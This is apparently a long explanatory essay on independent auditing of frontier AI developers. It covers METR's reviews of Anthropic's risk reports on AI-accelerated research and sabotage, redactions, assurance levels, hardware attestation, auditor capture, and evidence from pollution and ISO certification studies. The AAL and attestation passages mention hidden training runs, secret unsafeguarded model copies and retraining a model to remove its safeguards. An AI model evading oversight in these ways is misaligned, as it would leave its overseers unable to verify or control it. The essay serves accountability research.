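By METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier speed.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calculated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

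According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The assessor also had access to unreleased models, and their scores make that argument much harder to believe.

METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) was not the explanation. But researchers also use computing power to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. The argument uses a model in which

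$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

where labour includes research done by AI. In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs speeds it up by 100%. Whether AI should also get the credit for computing power that the company bought because of AI is partly a matter of definition. Outsiders can debate this with a simple model, but they need the company's records to find out how much each input actually grew.

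### Letting the developer correct errors

Before publishing, the assessor should let the developer read a draft and point out factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to do this without undue influence over the conclusions. The company could also use the review to soften criticism without readers ever finding out.

METR dealt with this danger well when it reviewed the February risk report. It published one review of the report as first received and a second that took account of Anthropic's planned changes. It explained the differences and recommended that readers rely on the first review. In March, METR (2026) had also published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

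METR agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Readers would not have learned this if METR had reported only a pass.

### Publishing some of the findings

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. In METR's case, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was entitled to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

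METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The public learned METR's estimate, its uncertainty, the analysis of test scores, and which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks stayed hidden. Readers know that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but they can't check METR's reasons. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts who saw it might still disagree.

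Summaries also omitted some of the published qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

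The redactions have a reasonable safety rationale. If the danger is that AI progress is becoming too fast, publishing methods for speeding it up would add to that danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell how many of them the danger alone would justify. METR doesn't always judge whether they are justified either. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February report, does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

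Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so assessors should spend their time producing new evidence. If they publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a competent assessor from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. When METR investigated an AI incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

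### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR also checked the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One issue was whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

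In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

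METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but nobody can measure this kind of acceleration to within 0.03, so the wording made a very close call look like a clear one. Only someone with access to the private version could have noticed this.

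Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment and had read only the redacted version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). We can compare them by returning to the orderly file of reviews by physicians who had actually seen an earlier model.

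An *AAL-1* audit, which gives limited assurance, covers a single system. The auditor can test several versions of the model, see its chain of thought, switch off its filters, interview a few key staff and read a small number of internal documents. The auditor takes the company's word for most other things, including how it trained the model. These methods can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork, but they can't rule out deliberate deception of any kind. The auditor would probably accept the physicians' file. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the earliest audits at this level.

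An *AAL-2* audit, which gives moderate assurance, covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. It reruns some of the company's tests and checks that customers are using the model it examined. Its conclusions rest mainly on evidence it gathered itself, but it still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. The audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or a secret training run. By comparing the physicians' file with the testing logs, the auditor would have a good chance of finding that the model was the wrong one.

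An *AAL-3* audit, which gives high assurance, covers everything the company does. For several years, auditors have white-box access to all models, monitor the company continuously, read relevant internal messages, and can examine any system or decision. The audit still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Auditors could detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but perhaps not a scheme that tampered with the monitoring. To hide the problem with the physicians' reviews, the developer would have to falsify its logs and keep its staff from mentioning the problem in their messages.

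An *AAL-4* audit, which gives very high assurance, assumes that the company has ample resources and will take any opportunity to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test samples of the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They aim to catch even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model that lack safeguards. They need to assume only that well-studied cryptography has no unknown weakness and that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade them. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think it might be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, but a hospital choosing a supplier does not need it.

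| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

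The costs are very rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

METR's November assessment resembles AAL-2 in its eleven-week length and its use of internal records and interviews, but METR didn't test the unreleased models. METR also relied on data that Anthropic supplied, so it couldn't have ruled out a determined attempt to deceive it.

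### Why findings expire

The models in Anthropic's August risk report dated from 15 July, and METR published its review of the R&D section sixteen weeks later. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, findings about what they can do will go out of date twice as fast.

A model can also pose risks before its public release. Anthropic's staff use new models before customers do, and some models never reach customers. According to Brinsa, METR therefore found it useful to know when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. An auditor that waits for a launch may miss months in which staff were already using a model to help build its successor.

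Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach validity conditions to their findings. An auditor of a medical model could state that the audit's conclusion holds only while the developer offers the same version, with the same filters and no new tools. If the developer breaks a condition, the finding lapses automatically, even if the certificate has two years left. This protects a hospital that uses the model only if someone notices the change and tells the hospital.

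How often an assessor should check something depends on how quickly it changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an occasional thorough review may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a separate review. Filters and other settings can change on any day, so the assessor needs software that monitors them continuously. In 2026 METR was already doing some of this by hand. It reviewed Anthropic's successive risk reports, tested new models before release and investigated after an incident. But most outside assessments at the end of 2025 were one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving assessors access to the new versions.

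### Proving a fact without revealing secrets

Technical methods may resolve some of the conflict between confidentiality and disclosure. The simplest methods are old ones, such as letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system analyze records too sensitive to share, then report only its conclusions to the auditor. The auditor would need to trust that system and know that the company had given it the real records.

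*Hardware attestation* lets a computer prove which software it is running. A chip in the computer contains a secret key from the manufacturer. When the computer loads a program or a model, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and signs the fingerprint with its key. Anyone can check the signature without being able to reconstruct the model from the fingerprint. An assessor could record the fingerprint of the medical model that the physicians reviewed, and the hospital could later check that the developer's server was running that model. The check would not reveal the developer's secrets or whether the physicians had done a good job.

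Fingerprints can also protect records. If each log entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, nobody can change an old entry without creating a mismatch with the fingerprint stored in the next one. The company can still write a false entry in the first place.

Proving that something did *not* happen is much harder. A chip's attestation covers only what that chip is running, so to rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for nearly all of the company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and can explain 97% of their use. The remaining 3% is more than 2 million chip-hours a month, which could be more than enough to retrain an existing model to remove its safeguards. The auditor also has to know that the list of chips is complete and that nobody has tampered with the chips, which is why an AAL-4 audit would include physical inspections.

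Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who want to know what is running on a rented machine, but extending it to everything a frontier developer does is still a research project. Brundage and colleagues called for funding and early pilots in January 2026, and METR's assessment that autumn still relied on company records and interviews. Even a working system would have met only part of the Commons committee's request. It might have proved, without revealing the test scores, that they were genuine and unaltered and that METR calculated its 1.9 from them, but it couldn't have shown whether METR drew the right conclusions from fifteen interviews.

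## Who chooses, pays and checks the assessor

Outsiders have to rely on the assessor's competence and honesty, because no chip can prove that an assessor judged interviews fairly. In most industries, the company under assessment picks and pays the assessor, so an assessor that reports a serious fault may lose the client.

METR avoided part of this problem by taking no fee from Anthropic, but it will still need Anthropic's permission to do another assessment. Developers take part in such assessments voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to future models.

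### Shopping for a pass

If several assessors offer the same certificate, careless developers will look for the most lenient one. Stricter assessors then lose business and may relax their standards to win it back.

Shopping around can work even if every assessor is honest. Suppose there are five assessors like the strict one described earlier, which passes 90% of good developers and 10% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. A bad developer that tries all five and hides its failures has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass. If 40 good developers and 60 bad ones all do this, nearly all of the good ones and about 25 of the bad ones get certified. The chance that a certified developer is good falls from 86% to 62%. Real assessors tend to use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so five attempts would probably help a bad developer less than this.

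Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to default. The company that issues the bond pays them, usually only if it decides to publish the rating. This was already a problem before the financial crisis of 2008. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Many complex financial products with the highest rating collapsed soon afterwards.

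*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the credit ratings market with some investors who understand the agencies' incentives and others who take ratings at face value. In the model, the market often works worse with two agencies than with one, even though two could give investors more information, because the issuer can buy only the favourable ratings and trusting investors don't ask about the others. Agencies also inflate ratings more for important clients and in booms, when more investors are trusting and a bad product is less likely to fail soon. The paper cites studies of real ratings that fit these predictions. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 clients brought in 80% of the business, and an assessor of frontier AI developers would depend on even fewer.

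An agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main credit rating agencies required issuers to pay in advance, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying in advance removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide the ones they dislike. The researchers therefore want agencies to disclose every rating an issuer asks for. They also warn that an agency already paid may put less effort into rating accurately, so somebody should oversee its methods.

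### When a good name is worth more than a bribe

An assessor or certifier is *captured* if it misreports in return for money or favours. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks when a certifier's concern for its reputation will prevent capture. In the model, buyers discover a product's true quality after they buy it and never again trust a certifier that has lied to them.

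Take the monopoly certifier from the earlier example, which publishes exact scores for a fee of 25 and earns an average of 12.5 per developer. An uncertified model then sells for 25 and a model with a certified score of 100 sells for 100, so a developer with a low score would pay up to 75 for a false certificate. The certifier stays honest if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\pi \ge \lambda B$$

where *π* is its average profit per developer from honest work, *B* is the largest bribe it could get, and *λ* is the fraction of the bribe's value that reaches it. One developer comes to market each period, and *δ* is the value today of a dollar earned one period from now. The left side is the value of all the honest business the certifier would lose.

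If *δ* is 0.95, that business is worth 19 × 12.5, or about 238, so the certifier turns down a bribe of 75. But if five certifiers share the market equally, each has future business worth only about 48, and each would take the bribe. Price competition would lower the value of future business further by reducing *π*. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that it may even require a fee above the one that maximizes a monopolist's profits. A higher fee leads more mediocre developers to stay uncertified, which raises the price of an uncertified model and makes a false certificate less valuable.

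*λ* is less than 1 when the payment is indirect. Strausz's example is the accounting firm Andersen, which Enron allegedly rewarded with lucrative additional deals for approving its false accounts. A rule against selling consulting to audit clients makes such favours harder to arrange. If the rule cut *λ* to 0.5, the bribe would be worth 37.5 to the certifier, and even the five competitors would stay honest.

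A certifier can also reduce the temptation to sell false certificates by publishing less detail. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that less precise certificates can keep a certifier honest when exact ones would not, because sellers will pay less for a false one. In the example, a plain pass for developers above 50 raises a model's price from 25 to 75, so a false pass is worth 50, compared with 75 for a false exact certificate.

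These results depend on buyers finding out the truth, so reputation gives the least protection for Potemkin attributes. If buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the monopoly certifier would face an expected loss of about 24 against a gain of 75.

An assessor may also cheat just to save work. In January 2002, Germany recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease. It seems the laboratory mainly wanted to cut costs.

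### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

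In practice, the system barely worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably inventing some of their measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly chose 233 for the reform and left the other 240 under the old system. The reform had four parts:

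- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

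The researchers also sent engineers to some of the 240 plants in the control group to measure how honest auditors were under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers placed 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

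The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some plants in both groups never submitted an audit, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 19 points. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the reform. So the improvement came from the same firms responding to different incentives, rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

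About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform than at plants in the control group. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the drop is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the control group strongly affect the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

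More inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, describes a second experiment that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the audit reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the reform when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had no comparison group for that change. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude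 with the engineers who checked them.

### What would work for AI developers

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If five developers each needed a $1 million audit, a levy raising $5 million in total would pay for them all. But a developer could still refuse to answer its assessor's questions. The law required Gujarat's plants to admit an auditor, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary scheme could reject one it didn't choose.

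Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms worked in the two regions each year and all took the same measurements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time staff. Many of these organisations focus on one subject, such as deception or biological risks, so a lottery could easily pick one without the necessary skills. Developers may also object to an assessor that already knows a competitor's secrets. A third party could instead choose a suitable assessor, which would still prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one.

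Rechecks work well for pollution because a second inspector can measure it again with the same equipment. A second AI assessor could rerun tests on a saved version of the model, draw a new sample of logs, or recalculate an estimate. It couldn't easily check whether the first had correctly interpreted an engineer's hesitation in an interview. Also, with only five audits a year, repeating a random 20% of them would produce one repeat a year on average, too few to tell which assessors are accurate. Rechecking a fifth of the findings in every audit would be better.

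Paying assessors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because somebody has to know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that might help, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An overseer could plant errors in a developer's test records, with the developer's consent, and pay assessors according to how many they find. But assessors might then look mainly for the kinds of errors an overseer can plant and neglect harder questions, such as whether the safety team can delay a launch.

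Better audits may also do little if nobody acts on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because an honest report could get their electricity cut off.

### Auditors' training, tenure and paymaster

Many companies hire auditors to check labour conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The data include at least two audits of each factory, so the researchers could compare what different teams reported at the same place.

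Audit teams reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the company buying its goods, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the auditors had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), the researchers' summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that training in auditing made a difference but higher academic degrees did not.

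This study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Nobody randomly assigned the audit teams or who paid them, and nobody rechecked the factories to count violations the auditors had missed. A returning auditor might report fewer violations because the factory had fixed them, though Short and colleagues accounted for each factory's number of previous audits. They add that buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and that interviews gave no sign that this decision depended on the factory's record.

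If the results hold for AI, auditing experience is useful but familiarity with one client is a danger. A scheme should move experienced assessors between developers instead of bringing in beginners. It should also be careful about hiring people for their machine-learning degrees alone, because a good researcher may not know how to tell that a company prepared its test records the week before the visit.

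A bad audit can have severe consequences. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### Is reputation enough?

Some people would leave the choosing, paying and checking of assessors to the market, because an assessor's business depends mostly on its reputation. Strausz writes that capture is relatively rare and that certifiers generally seem able to resist it. Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal is a warning to other auditors. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

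But outsiders can't tell a captured assessor from an honest one until someone discovers the capture. Gujarat's auditors would have seemed fairly reliable to anyone who read only their reports. The rating agencies gave top ratings to products that collapsed, even though they had famous names and few competitors, which should have kept them honest according to Strausz's model. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets need a regulator to keep reporting reliable.

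METR is a better example for the optimists. It published its disagreements with Anthropic, and its influence depends on outsiders believing it. But no fee was at stake, so its conduct is weak evidence of how an assessor would behave if a few developers paid most of its salaries.

### Remedies for AI

Bogen and colleagues warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The table lists the main proposals for keeping assessors independent and competent.

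| Remedy | What it addresses | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Fear of losing a paying client | The developer may still control access |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Few assessors have the right skills |
| Rotation | Cosy relationships | Each new team has to learn how the company works |
| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a former employer, or hopes of a job | Many experts have worked for a developer recently |
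| Disclosure of financial ties | Hidden conflicts of interest | The conflict remains after disclosure |
| Accreditation | Incompetent assessors | It can keep good newcomers out |
| An overseer of auditors | Careless or dishonest audits | It needs legal powers and could itself be captured |

A levy on developers, a regulator or business customers could fund a pool. Insurers could also hire the assessors. Brundage and colleagues see promise in this because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about harms it would have to pay for, which may not include harm to strangers or catastrophic losses above the policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat, but they want to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

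If developers keep paying assessors directly, a scheme can limit how much an assessor depends on any one of them. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An assessor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to keep each under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The assessor could take on other work, or the scheme could set a higher limit.

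Rotation also works less well when few assessors are qualified. If there are only three and each serves for three years, the first will return to a developer six years after its term ends. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, and its auditors still filed false reports, so rotation is not enough if nobody checks the work.

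Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. A long wait could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

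The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires assessors to disclose financial dependence and forbids payment that depends on results. Disclosure helps a hospital decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't reduce the assessor's dependence.

### Accrediting and overseeing assessors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that September's White House accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Two developers could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the gap is real. Desai also proposes disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work, which would put demands on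 Schellman too.

Brundage and colleagues have an interest in more auditing, because it would bring more work to the AI assessors and certifiers that employ some of them, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and special endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would help the profession grow.

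Credit ratings show how official recognition can go wrong. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission created a status for rating agencies whose ratings it recognized. Mergers reduced the original seven holders to three, and the commission admitted no new agency until 2003. Accreditation can therefore create the concentrated market that Strausz's model supports without making assessors honest. The Gujarat auditors were also accredited, and that did not keep them honest.

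An accreditor that only examines qualifications won't discover that an auditor invented its readings, so Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit so that it could pay more than the government does, but governments would approve its standards. It would inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which is close to what the engineers did in Gujarat.

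The overseer could be captured as well. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. More than one government could have the power to appoint and remove board members. This would take time and new laws, so in the meantime Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reviews of audit quality. If AI companies provided most of the money, the reviewers would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors they were reviewing.

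An honest auditor may also need legal protection. A developer whose share price falls after a critical report could sue, and even a lawsuit without merit might ruin a small non-profit. Auditors might then avoid the riskiest systems, where their work is most needed. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Careless auditors could still be liable.

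## Whether certification changes what firms do

An honest assessor can establish that a developer tests its models carefully, but not whether the prospect of a certificate made it more careful. To find that out, researchers have to compare certified firms with uncertified ones. They have mostly studied factories and restaurants, and they disagree about how much effect certificates and public grades have.

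### Better firms or improved firms

Certified firms may outperform others only because good firms are more likely to apply. If bad firms are more likely to apply, as Edelman found for TRUSTe's seal, certified firms may look worse than others even if certification improved them.

Suppose factories with a certificate average 10 chemical spills a year and factories without one average 14. It would be tempting to conclude that the certificate prevents 4 spills. But suppose that, before any of them had a certificate, the first group averaged 12 spills and the second 15. The first group has improved by 2 and the second by 1, so the certificate can take credit for only 1:

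$$(10-12)-(14-15)=-1$$

Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that without the certificate both groups would have improved by the same amount. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, factories tend to apply just after hiring a more careful manager, who would have reduced spills anyway.

Matching makes the assumption more plausible. The researcher compares each certified factory with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past record, but can't match on things nobody recorded, such as the manager's attitude. It also helps if factories get their certificates in different years, which economists call *staggered adoption*. A new law in 1999 might reduce spills everywhere, but it wouldn't explain why one factory improved in 1997 and another in 2001, each just after getting its certificate.

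To pass an audit, a factory may make its improvements in the year before it, so a comparison that starts on the day of certification would miss them.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, launched in 1996. To earn the certificate, a facility has to set environmental goals, train staff, assign responsibilities and audit itself. An outside auditor then checks that this management system exists, but the standard does not require the facility to pollute less.

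*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air laws, 151 of which had the certificate by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance. They controlled for each facility's compliance record in 1995 and 1996, size, industry and past inspections, and for state policies. To deal with selection, they estimated how likely each facility was to join and adjusted the comparison accordingly.

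Researchers estimated that certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they round to about 25 days a year. Because the sample had only 151 certified facilities, the range of uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 52 days.

Most of the estimated effect comes from the adjustment for selection. On average, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only 4 days a year. The estimate is much larger because the model implies that the facilities that joined would otherwise have done worse than average. This is plausible, since facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied. But it rests on assumptions that are hard to check. One is that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by affecting whether it joins. Potoski and Prakash defend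 this on the grounds that clean air rules mostly govern equipment and reporting, not quantities. They get similar results without this assumption, but then they have to rely on another about the statistical distribution of unmeasured factors.

*Covenants with weak swords* (2005), a companion paper by the same researchers, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. It covered more than 3,000 facilities and again adjusted for past records and selection.

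King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, got a less favourable result from 7,899 US manufacturing facilities between 1995 and 2001. They distinguished between having an environmental management system and having it certified. They counted a facility as having a system if it reported a production change that could reduce waste and attributed the change to a source such as an internal audit or a formal employee suggestion scheme. To measure performance, they compared each facility's toxic waste with the amount expected for its size and industry.

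Certified facilities were more likely to have a working system, and facilities with a system tended to improve the following year. But certification itself was not significantly associated with improvement. King and colleagues warn that most certificates were too recent for an effect to show up clearly. A facility also had to report a waste-reducing change to count as having a system, which makes the association between systems and improvement less impressive.

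### Why the two results can both be right

King and colleagues consider their findings consistent with those of Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate the decision to build a management system from the decision to certify it. To see how much this matters, suppose that 100 factories earn the certificate, of which 60 already had a management system and 40 built one to qualify. If a system reduces a factory's waste by 5% and the certificate does nothing else, the scheme has reduced waste at the 100 factories by an average of 2%.

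Comparing the certified factories with factories that have no system shows a reduction of 5%, which overstates the certificate's effect because most of the certified factories would have had a system anyway. If the comparison is instead with uncertified factories that do have a system, there is no reduction. This understates the effect because it leaves out the benefit of the 40 systems that exist only because of the certificate.

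The true effect therefore depends on how many firms build the system for the sake of the certificate. In the study by King and colleagues, about 3,300 facilities showed signs of a system before 1995, when the certificate didn't yet exist. For them, the certificate was a way to get credit for work they had already done. That credit can still be useful to a customer and may help a firm justify keeping the system, but it doesn't reduce pollution by itself.

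Firms seem to have used the certificate mainly to reassure buyers who couldn't observe them directly. Facilities were more likely to certify if their likely buyers were far away or abroad, or if they had the same corporate owner as a likely buyer. King and colleagues suggest that suppliers that share an owner with a buyer face less competition, so the buyer has more reason to worry that they will reduce their effort.

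Facilities certified to ISO 14001 produced more toxic waste than their peers, allowing for size and industry, although some members of the committee that wrote the standard had told the US Congress that it would single out environmentally superior companies. King and colleagues think weak performers had more to gain from a management system and more need to show buyers that they were trying to improve. They conclude that the more a standard's practices help the firms that adopt them, the less likely its certificate is to identify the best firms. If an AI developer held a certificate of this kind, a hospital could reasonably infer that the developer has a management system, but not that it is safer than an uncertified rival.

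### ISO 9001 and business results

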